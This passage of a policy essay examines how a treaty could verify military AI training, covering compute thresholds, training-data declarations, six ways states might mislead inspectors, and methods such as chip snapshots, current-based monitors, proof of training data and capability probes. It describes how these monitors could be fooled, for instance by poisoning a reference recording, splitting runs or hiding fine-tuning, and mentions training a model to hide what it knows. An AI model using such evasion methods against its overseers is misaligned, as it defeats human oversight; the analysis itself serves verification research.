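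An agency could solve this by training a separate model for each group of secrets. If it trained ten models, each on a tenth of the data, each would take a tenth of the compute and might stay under a threshold that a single model trained on all the data would exceed.

### How low the threshold would have to be

Put side by side, the estimates leave little room for a useful compute figure:

| Training run | Estimated operations | Main assumptions |
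| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training of Unit 8200's model | 5.5 × 10^22 | 70 billion parameters, 1.3 tokens per word |
| Detector on Ukraine's 5 million frames | 3.9 × 10^20 | YOLOv8x, 100 passes |
| Detector on COCO | 4.6 × 10^19 | YOLOv8x, 500 passes |
| Fine-tuning of ChatBIT | 7.8 × 10^18 | 1,000 tokens per record, one pass |

A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover Unit 8200's model under the first set of assumptions, but not if the model had 7 billion parameters. Covering the Ukrainian detector would require a threshold of about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Anyone who could rent an eight-chip server for a little over a day could cross that threshold, including hospitals training models on scans and farm suppliers training them on pictures of crops.

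A threshold low enough to catch ChatBIT would be below the compute of the COCO run, which a student could do as coursework. The median biological model with known compute in the Joint Research Centre's survey used over 30 times as much as ChatBIT's fine-tuning. A general threshold this low would overwhelm any inspectorate with civilian models, and only a tiny minority of the models it covered would be military.

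In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make one of the fullest cases for using compute to govern AI, but they name specialised military AI as a small-scale use that could pose major risks and probably needs other approaches. They also advise regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. This would exempt nearly every model in the table.

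### Using a data test or an end-use test

A data test would at least exclude the hospitals and the farmers' suppliers. It could apply to models trained on more than a set amount of combat footage or intercepted speech, regardless of compute. Unit 8200's model would probably fall under it, although nobody outside the unit knows how much of the 100 billion words came from surveillance. Ukraine's detectors would too. ChatBIT would fall outside a rule limited to government-held data. A broader rule on military subjects might cover it, but would also cover a model trained on a publisher's archive of military history.

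Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents instead of training on them, is a larger gap in the threshold. German describes systems that limit an analyst's search to documents matching the analyst's clearance and then delete the exchange. One supplier, Ask Sage, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 US government agencies in April.

According to Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret*, the Israeli army also has Genie, a chatbot on its closed internal network that uses retrieval to give commanders battlefield information. A threshold on training data would apply to Unit 8200's model but not to Genie, even if both answered the same question about the same person. A state subject to such a threshold would have a strong reason to choose retrieval, which already suits its secrecy rules.

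An end-use test like the one in the Treasury Department's investment rule would cover all of these systems. It would also cover a model that translates captured manuals, so it would work better for deciding which models must be declared than for deciding which to ban. A ban would need an additional limit, and neither compute nor data provides a good one in these fields.

The tests also differ in what an outsider could see:

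| Test | What an outsider might see | What would probably stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Large data centres and chip purchases | One server training a detector |
| Data | Drone flights, sharing agreements, labelling contracts | Which images or messages went into which model |
| End use | Budgets, contracts, exercises, captured weapons | Software that analysts use inside a headquarters |

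The public learned about these cases from other sources. Sayedoff gave a lecture, security sources spoke to journalists, and the ChatBIT team published a paper. Ukraine announced its platform to get companies to join. The Intercept had to sue to get more than 400 pages on the American contracts, many of them heavily redacted. Outsiders learned what each project was for, and sometimes roughly how much data it had, but not how much compute it used. This favours an end-use test, but a treaty that punished states for what they disclosed would soon end the lectures and announcements.

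Suppliers may not know the end use either. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Cheung found that it had not stopped researchers connected with the Chinese army. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren.

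Captured weapons are probably the best evidence that a model was made for targeting. If an enemy captures a drone with its computer intact, engineers may be able to extract the detector and test what it recognises. The tests could show that it was made for targeting without revealing how many operations its training took. Intelligence models run on their owner's servers, so they provide no comparable evidence.

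### Whether larger models would make a compute threshold useful

Current models may be a poor guide to future ones. A detector like YOLOv8x learns from individual labelled images, but developers can also train large vision models on unlabelled video and then teach them specific tasks. In 2025, Meta released a model of this kind for ordinary images, DINOv3, whose largest version has 7 billion parameters.

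If a ministry trained a model of that size on the 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage, taking one frame per second and cutting each frame into 1,600 patches, a single pass through the data would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. A threshold of 10^23 would then cover a targeting model, and inspectors would be looking for about 100 H100s running for a month instead of one server running for a day or two.

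Intelligence models could grow even faster. If a company further trained a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 100 billion tokens of classified reports, that further training alone would take 6 × 10^23 operations. A military could plausibly have that much text, since Unit 8200 reportedly had 100 billion words in one language. The Pentagon also wants the best commercial models. Michael said that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month, or even every week. A military that always wants the newest large model will use a lot of compute if it trains that model on its own data.

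These are fair reasons to keep a compute figure in reserve for intelligence models, but they are weaker for targeting. A drone needs a model that fits on its chip, and Cheung reports that Chinese military experts are prioritizing small models for front-line use. A ministry might still train a large vision model and use it to label footage or train a small detector. A cap could limit the large model, but the ministry could have people label the footage instead, as Maven did in 2017. Only the ministry's own tests could show whether a large model finds, say, camouflaged artillery that a small detector misses.

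## How a state could misreport its training data

Chip records can't show what data a model was trained on, so a treaty that limited military models by their data would rely on states' formal declarations of their models, training runs and datasets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying rules on large training runs, assumes that a developer may benefit from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. This assumption is reasonable for a state that wants to stay in a treaty because the treaty restrains its rivals.

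### What AI companies disclose now

The closest existing equivalent to such a declaration is the EU's mandatory summary of training data. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish one, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. However, companies don't have to give the exact mix of sources, and they report the amount of each type of data only as one of three very broad ranges. The table applies these ranges to datasets from the previous section.

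| Dataset | Approximate size | Range on the EU form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatBIT's dialogue records, at 1,000 tokens each | 100 million tokens | Under 1 billion tokens |
| Unit 8200's Arabic text | 130 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
| Ukraine's Avengers images | 5 million frames | 1 million to 1 billion images |
| Ukrainian drone footage | 500,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours |

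An agency with 70 times as much text as Unit 8200 would tick the same box, and nobody could calculate any domain's share of the training data from the answers.

Companies were slow to fill in even this form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five, for Microsoft's Phi-4, wasn't labelled as a summary. Microsoft answered the question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

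More summaries appeared around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept grading them from A+ to F. By December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. A few of its entries:

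| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | No summary found | No summary found |

These grades measure how fully and clearly a company filled in the form. They can't show whether the answers are true, because the graders see only what the company published.

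Much of the missing information is basic. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires a list of the top 10% by volume. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but not which of its dated versions. Some wrote that they "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, which leaves unclear whether they had used it. *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported that the 10% rule was unclear and that vague wording might encourage companies to disclose less.

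Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) covers a model that an arms inspector might well want to examine. The model is designed to find and fix software flaws and is built on two earlier Microsoft models. Microsoft gives the total training data as more than 10 trillion tokens and says that later training added cybersecurity tasks, including writing proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. It doesn't say how much of the data concerned security, and it leaves some private datasets unnamed because of confidentiality terms. It lists nine sets of synthetic data for coding but none for cybersecurity, although it says elsewhere that the training included synthetic cyber tasks. These gaps need not be dishonest, since the form doesn't require developers to report how much of the data came from each domain. But an inspector couldn't use the summary to apply any of the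 data tests discussed so far.

Companies are no more open outside the EU's process. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of openness. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 points for data, compute and other inputs. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on these, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three each. One company earned all 34, so fuller disclosure is possible. The average for all 100 points fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, though some of the criteria also became stricter. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

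### Six ways to mislead inspectors

A state can mislead others with a false declaration, which breaks the rule, or with an accurate one that exploits the rule's wording to defeat its purpose. Other states can punish a breach, but they have to renegotiate the rule to close a loophole.

**Civilian labels.** A ministry could list intercepted phone calls as "conversational Arabic" or drone footage as "aerial photographs". If the treaty requires states to declare all intercepted messages, the first label is a lie. If it refers only to "military data" without defining the term, the ministry can argue that a call about shopping is civilian. Relabelling takes almost no effort. The finished model might reveal it, for example by identifying a rival's tanks in infrared images or producing the nicknames of the rival's officers. A contract to label thousands of pictures of air-defence radars might also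 reveal it.

**Dilution.** Under a majority-share rule, a state can legally dilute its specialist data with ordinary text, which cost about $630,000 in the earlier protein example. Its declaration would be accurate, so it would match the chip records. Inspectors might wonder why a specialist model needed trillions of tokens of ordinary text, but they would have no breach to report. A state could avoid the expense by falsely claiming to have used the extra text, but the declared training would then need about twice as many operations as the chips had performed.

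**Missing stages.** A state could describe the first stage of training accurately and leave out the fine-tuning. This would violate a treaty that defines training to include every stage, as the EU form does. If the treaty doesn't define training, the state can claim that fine-tuning doesn't count. The omission would be hard to find in chip records because fine-tuning can take little chip time. The fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 chip-hours, roughly 1/2,000 of the chip time for a run of 10^23 operations. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing that the model's answers contained information that could not have come from the declared data, but the state could show them a copy of the model saved before the fine-tuning.

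A state could also present a new model as an update to an old one. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the digital-policy think tank Open Future, warned that companies might do this in the EU, where models released before August 2025 don't need a training-data summary until August 2027. If a military treaty exempted existing models, a ministry could keep training one of them for years under its old name.

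A ministry could train one model on secret reports, have it write 5 billion tokens of text, and train a second model on that text. It could then truthfully declare the second model's data as synthetic, which would break the rule only if the treaty required states to trace synthetic data to its origin. With a 100-billion-parameter model, generating the text would cost about $1,250 at the chip rental price used earlier, on top of the cost of training the first model.

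The European Commission anticipated this problem in its disclosure form. A company that generates training data with a model that isn't on the market must describe what that model was trained on, if it knows and if the description is needed to stop companies from evading the form's other requirements. In practice, the answers can lack detail. Microsoft says that it used internal models to generate some of its coding data, but not what most of those models were trained on. A treaty could require states to declare every model that produced training data. Inspectors could then ask which declared model generated a synthetic dataset, and a state that couldn't produce that model would have to explain why.

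**Undeclared runs and sites.** Leaving out a whole training run is an obvious breach. Shavit also describes less obvious ones. A developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended, so that every reported run stays below the threshold. A government could make several firms each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that inspecting any single firm is less likely to reveal it.

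A secret site costs more than a false label because the state has to buy, house and staff a separate set of chips. Purchases and electricity use could expose a site used for a very large run. But 100 H100s, enough for 10^23 operations in a month, draw only about 70 kilowatts before cooling, too little to stand out on a military base. Shavit's design does not cover small-scale training, and it can't account for many chips sold before monitoring began. Most of the targeting models in the previous section would need only a single server, so their training might be discovered only if an engineer talked about it.

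**Secrecy exemptions.** A state could admit that a model exists but refuse to describe its data. If the treaty exempts classified data, the refusal is allowed, but a state can overuse the exemption. If it doesn't, the refusal is a breach, though one that other states can see. The main harm is a loss of trust. Inspectors could track how often each state claims the exemption, and negotiators could limit the share of a ministry's training compute that the exemption may cover.

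### Honest mistakes

Some false declarations would be accidents. Nobody at a company that trains on trillions of tokens has read more than a tiny fraction of them. A developer that starts from another company's base model may know only what that company published about it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which affects whether the test scores are meaningful. Measurement adds further error, since a keyword search and a classifier can give very different estimates of how much of the same data belongs to a given domain.

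The EU form lets a company leave gaps for a model released before August 2025 if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as the company discloses the gaps and explains them. If a treaty made the same allowance, a state that had deleted its records on purpose could exploit it.

The US investment rule offers one way to decide when a state is to blame for misreporting. In the version the Treasury Department proposed in 2024, investors counted as knowing a fact if they actually knew it, were aware that it was highly probable, or would have learned it through a reasonable and diligent inquiry. If a treaty held states responsible only for what they actually knew, a ministry could avoid responsibility by never examining its own data. A duty to inquire would close that loophole, although inspectors would have to agree on how much searching is reasonable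 for a dataset of several trillion tokens.

The pattern of errors can also help distinguish mistakes from cheating. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true figure, while a cheating state's declared figures would tend to fall just below the threshold. Nuclear inspectors already expect a plant's accounts to be slightly off, and they investigate when the difference is too large for measurement error or recurs in the same direction. A treaty could let states correct a declaration without penalty for a fixed period, which would give an honest ministry a reason to recheck its figures.

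### North Korea's plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states aren't diverting it to weapons. Its agreement with North Korea came into force in April 1992, and the country submitted its first declaration on 4 May, according to the IAEA. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

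Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste that North Korea said came from the same operation. The two should have matched, but the IAEA found that they did not. Chemists can also estimate when plutonium was separated by measuring the americium that slowly builds up in it afterward. The analysis pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared. The agency couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

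To check North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration, the IAEA asked to take samples at two sites that seemed to be connected with nuclear waste. North Korea had covered and landscaped one of them that autumn, and its officials objected that taking samples would not be "normal" during such a visit, according to the IAEA's director general. In February 1993 he invoked the agency's right to a special inspection, which North Korea also refused. A decade later, the IAEA still could not verify the declaration.

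Inspectors caught North Korea because two samples that should have matched under its account did not. Inspectors of training data could make similar checks, for example by comparing the declared amount of data with the chip time used, or the declared data with the information the model can reproduce. But a model's parameters are a much poorer record of its history than plutonium, which holds a physical record that is very hard to alter. Parameters don't show when training took place, and different datasets can produce much the same ability. A ministry can also delete files without leaving physical evidence comparable to a nuclear waste tank.

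The case is also discouraging because the agency never established the true amount, even though it had strong evidence against the declaration within about six months. The amount matters under a data threshold, since a state might still be below the limit after hiding 1 billion tokens but exceed it after hiding 100 billion.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1987 the convention's members exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, but the Soviet declarations left out the weapons work.

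People exposed most of this. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that didn't fit the official explanation, though their hosts kept denying that there was a weapons programme. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

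This case resembles training data more closely than the plutonium case does. Fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and the same drone footage can train a model for rescue work or for targeting, so a state could plausibly claim a civilian purpose for either. But some of the best evidence against the Soviet Union came from an accidental leak into a nearby city, and a training run can't produce that kind of evidence. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet no one as senior as Pasechnik came forward until 14 years after the convention entered into force. A dozen engineers could train a targeting model, so far fewer people might talk.

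### Why militaries have more to hide

Companies withhold information about training data to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such suit. Companies may also have been stalling. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* compared the large developers to players in a game of chicken, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. A regulator can make waiting riskier, and most of the EU summaries appeared only once fines were close or already possible.

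No treaty body could fine a major military power in this way, and a military would lose more by being honest than a company would. The EU form requires companies to state the languages in their data and the date they last collected any, details that are fairly harmless for a company. If an intelligence agency declared that it had a rival navy's radio messages up to March, the rival would learn that someone had been listening and could change its codes. Satellite images would show how much detail the cameras can pick up. A list of unpatched software flaws would let the other side fix them, making the data nearly worthless. A careless description of material from an informant could get that person killed.

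An honest state would therefore have nearly as much reason to hide its data as a dishonest one. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, but it would be much weaker evidence between militaries. Negotiators could protect sources by asking only for the amount and general type of data, without dates or places, but the EU's summaries already work much like this and are too vague to apply a threshold to.

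The need to protect intelligence sources can also keep a government from making an accusation. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of the suspect North Korean sites. Showing them revealed relatively little, since North Korea knew it was under American satellite surveillance. Evidence about a dataset would more often come from an informant or a hacked network inside the ministry, and a government that used it to expose a false declaration might lose the source.

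## Checking a declaration about training data

An inspectorate must check whether the training runs listed in a declaration happened as described, and whether the state ran any others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that a state needs to defeat only one of the checks and will presumably pick the weakest. Inspectors would probably start with the chips, because they can count them without seeing any data.

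### Matching runs to chips

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how many operations a state's chips performed and compare the total with the declared training runs. For example, 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 60 days. If the state declares one run of 10^24 operations, about half of that capacity is unexplained. The chips may have been idle, or they may have been used to answer users' questions or train another model.

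Shavit's 2023 design would add evidence from the chips themselves:

1. Governments register every advanced chip when it leaves the factory and record each later owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model's parameters that the chip is holding. It also stores a hash of the snapshot, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data and that doesn't reveal the data.
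3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For every hash, the owner has to produce the matching parameters and a training transcript, which contains the data in the order used, the settings, and copies of the model saved along the way.

A hash that matches no declared transcript points to an undeclared run, even a small one. But small runs leave few snapshots. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of finding evidence within a month, if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average:

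| Compute limit | Model trained with that much | Inspections a year, owner of 1,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 243 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | Google's PaLM | 29 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | A projected larger model | 7 | 771 |

These odds apply to runs that use at least twice the limit. At a limit of 10^22, the same formula gives about 7,600 inspections a year for an owner of 1,000 chips, so inspectors would have to examine each chip seven or eight times.

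Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could enforce a limit of 10^25 operations on 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Lower limits require more inspections, so a domain-specific threshold of 10^23 would need roughly 23,000 inspectors.

A military could exploit a gap in the design. Owners also run climate models and other scientific software on AI chips, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these from AI training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first. A defence ministry that simulates weapons would have a plausible reason to ask for many exemptions.

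### Measuring chips from the outside

Inspectors could also attach their own sensors, so they wouldn't have to rely on software inside a rival's chips. But a chip's power use doesn't reliably show how many operations it performed. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its rated speed, depending on the task and how well engineers have tuned it. A state could also declare computations it never performed to hide undeclared ones.

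Recognising that a chip is training a model is easier than counting its operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that used signals such as power and network traffic to identify AI training in cooperative data centres, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against an owner who disguises the work.

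In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a chip and fitted a model to the permitted activities, idling and inference (running a finished model). The monitor flagged anything that didn't look like them. It caught at least 99.9% of the short windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor found all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

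The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each chip at a 1,000-chip site triggered false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 2,700 a day. The monitor depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of trouble.

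This method is harder to apply at a site with permission to train, because training is one of the declared activities. Inspectors would have to tell a declared run from an undeclared one by its current, but Kimpson's experiment only distinguished training from idling and inference.

A state could also split a large run into pieces. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud companies to spot customers who do this, but a defence ministry that owns its data centre has no cloud company watching it.

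### Proof of training data

Chip records can show that a training run took place and roughly how big it was. To verify what data went into it, inspectors need a proof of training data, a procedure by which a developer convinces them that the declared data produced a given model. Inspectors could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

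Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a cheaper protocol:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together, adds a random number of its own choosing and hashes the result. This gives a single number, the seed.
2. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order in which it will see the data. If the developer changes one letter in one document, both come out completely different.
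3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. The developer gives the checker the data, code and checkpoints. The checker recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting parameters and the order follow from it.
5. The checker tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of having just learned from the data that the developer listed for that stage.
6. The checker retrains a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's. Chips introduce small random differences, so the match has to be close but not exact.

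The seed stops a developer from training a model and then inventing a harmless dataset to declare. An invented dataset would give a different seed, and so different starting weights and a different data order, which would not match the saved checkpoints.

The test in step 5 relies on a quirk of training. For a short time after a model sees a document, it predicts that document unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this as

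M = (average error on held-out data) − (error on the document)

Held-out data is material that the developer kept out of training, selected using the seed. M jumps at the checkpoint just after the model trains on a document, then slowly falls. If a developer claims to have used some news articles in the seventh segment but didn't, M won't jump at the seventh checkpoint.

The checker can use the same measure to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. The checker first finds the cutoff below which the smallest tenth of jumps for held-out items fall, then counts how many of the claimed items fall below it. If the model trained on all of the claimed items, very few will. If the developer skipped half, those items will behave like held-out data, and at least 5% of all the claimed items will fall below the cutoff. Dividing 5% by 10% gives one-half, an upper estimate of the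 share that the developer skipped.

### What the protocol caught

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with 18 checkpoints. That training takes about 6.5 × 10^18 operations by the formula, slightly less than the estimate for fine-tuning ChatBIT. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. The memory effect was clearer in larger models.

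| False claim | What gave it away |
| --- | --- |
| Presenting parts of two separate runs as one | Parameters jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the earlier data |
| Smoothing over the join with made-up checkpoints | The made-up checkpoints showed no memory of the data listed for them |
| Omitting 5%, 50% or 95% of the claimed data | The memory test, on a 1% sample |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment, either 5% extra computer code or 50% extra web text | Parameters moved further than usual, and retraining gave a different result |

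The new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. That excludes retraining, which takes a lot of compute if checkpoints are far apart. Repeating one of GPT-2's 18 segments takes about 5.6% of the compute used for the full run.

Undeclared additions matter most for a military threshold, since a ministry would usually want to hide data rather than invent it. The memory test can't detect them, because the checker can't test for documents it doesn't have. The 5% of extra code was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of GPT-2's training data, and the checker still noticed it. But Choi and colleagues say their defences would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments. A developer could also drop some declared data from the segment where it added data, so that the parameters move about as far as expected.

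For a large model, a small fraction of the training data can still be a lot of text. If a developer trains on 20 trillion tokens and saves 1,000 checkpoints, each segment between checkpoints contains 20 billion tokens. The 305 million tokens of biology text that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning would be about 1.5% of one segment, a smaller share than any Choi and colleagues tried.

Retraining would reveal such an addition only if the checker happened to choose that segment. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) gives the odds for a similar scheme. If the developer has falsified a of the m segments in a run and the checker repeats v segments, the chance of missing every false one is about e^(−av/m). With 2,500 segments, 5 falsified and 50 repeated, the checker misses all 5 about 90% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding a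 single false segment, the checker would have to repeat 90% of the run.

The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, including training a model to hack simulated networks, because nobody can specify the data in advance. Choi and colleagues tested only language models and warn that the memory test may need changes for image models, which are trained on the same pictures many times. The detectors in targeting software are image models.

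### Forged records and later fixes

The protocol builds on proof of learning, a 2021 scheme that was meant to show who had trained a model. Within about a year, other researchers found ways to forge its records. Choi and colleagues report that their protocol defeats every published forgery that works on a large scale, mainly because the seed stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point or data order. They don't claim to have proved it secure, and they expect new attacks.

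Baker and colleagues have since collected further checks. For example, a genuine series of checkpoints should improve at roughly the rate that scaling laws predict. The training code should also have the structure of ordinary training, since a developer could otherwise submit a program that just loads finished parameters from a file. Baker and colleagues note that experimental tests of such methods have been limited.

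Two newer designs make the record harder to forge by controlling where the training or the checking takes place. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype in which the developer submits the model, data and settings to a platform, which trains the model and signs a record of the hashes. So far it handles only classification and regression on tables and images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers fine-tuning by a company that won't reveal its model. The customer repeats selected blocks of the computation inside protected hardware and compares the results with the company's record. The blocks don't depend on each other, so several machines can check them at once.

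Either design could help an honest ministry prove what it had done, but a ministry could still fine-tune a copy of a clean base model after proving the model's origin.

A proof of training data also doesn't establish what the data is about. Berghoff makes this point about poisoned data, and it applies equally to phone calls labelled as conversational Arabic. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare word or symbol frequencies with those expected for the declared type of data, have an AI model read the data, or ask the state to show where a random sample came from, for instance by pointing to its place in a public dataset.

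### Testing the finished model

If the undeclared data never appears in the records, inspectors can look for its effects in the model. In membership inference, they try to determine whether the model was trained on a particular document. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the document, on the assumption that models better predict text they were trained on.

The signal is weak in large language models, which are trained on most documents only once or a few times, among billions of others. In 2024, a team led by Michael Duan tested several methods on the Pythia models and found that the methods barely beat guessing in most cases. In 2025, a team led by Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind tried much stronger methods on models with up to 1 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, these methods ranked a training document above an unused one less than 70% of the time, compared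 with 50% for guessing.

Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect, because developers train on it last and often repeat it. However, Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect weakens near the end of training, when parameter updates are usually smaller.

Inspectors can also combine many weak results. If they have 10,000 candidate messages, they can compare the model's average error on these with its average error on similar messages that can't have been in its training data. The two sets have to be very similar. If the comparison set comes from a later year, the model's error on it may be higher just because the messages mention new names and events.

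An inspectorate will rarely have the candidate messages, but a rival state might. A navy that suspects its radio traffic has ended up in another country's model, for example, has the originals. It could also plant invented phrases in its messages and later see whether the model completes them. But it would need access to the model, and asking about a message would reveal to the other side that the message mattered.

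In a capability probe, inspectors ask questions that a model trained on the declared data should be unable to answer. They don't need the original documents to do this. The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues support the idea, since their filtered models did little better than guessing. If a state declares no material on a subject and its model answers most of the questions correctly, the declaration is probably wrong.

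But a positive result would be little help in estimating the amount of undeclared data. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 100,000 tokens to undo their filtering of medical text, so a probe might detect a breach without showing whether the state had used 100,000 tokens or 100 billion. A negative result is even less informative, because a developer can train a model to hide what it knows.

Inspectors also have to be sure they are testing the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to do this with protected hardware, which would compute a hash of the model during training, testing and use and confirm that the hashes match. It estimates that the technology is one to four years away, partly because existing AI chips may not be secure enough. Even then, the military would need the hardware wherever it used the model, including on drones.

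### Measuring secret data without reading it

Choi and colleagues assume that the developer gives the checker all its data and trusts the checker to keep it safe. No intelligence agency would agree to that. An agency might agree to release one fact, such as whether its domain compute exceeds 10^23 operations, if nothing else could leak.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster for this purpose, a small set of computers that both sides have examined and that have no connection to the outside world. It could measure domain compute as follows:

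1. The agency gives inspectors a hash of its dataset, which reveals nothing but prevents later changes.
2. Both sides agree on a program that labels each item as domain data or not.
3. The agency loads the data, training code and checkpoints into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster retrains some segments, to show that this data produced the model.
5. The program labels the data, calculates the domain compute and prints "above" or "below".

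The two sides would then wipe or destroy the storage. The agency gives away very little, because only one word leaves the cluster. The risk grows if inspectors may ask more questions, because a single answer to "Does the data contain this phrase?" could expose a source. The agency would want to see every question in advance, but Baker and colleagues point out that a state can prepare for tests it has seen.

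Labelling is the weakest step because it depends on how the agency got the data, and the transcript of an intercepted phone call may look just like one from a public collection. A workable rule might count all text as domain data unless the agency can trace it to a public source or a declared contract. This would overstate an honest agency's share of domain data, but it would remove the advantage of labelling data as civilian.

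Building a computer that two rivals both trust is difficult too. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on MIRI's website, proposes a sealed environment in which both sides need to trust only simple analog parts. The digital parts check each other by repeating the same computations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would tap a cluster's network traffic and keep a record for later checking. The record could help show that the cluster ran nothing undeclared, but others would have to decide whether the declared work followed the rules.

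**Trusted hardware.** The second option is trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside ordinary chips. Data stays encrypted outside the protected area, and the chip signs a statement about which program it ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Ansari notes that versions for AI chips don't yet cover work spread across several chips. That rules out large training runs but not every military fine-tune, since a single H100 could do the 2.4 × 10^20 operations of the earlier cybersecurity example in a week.

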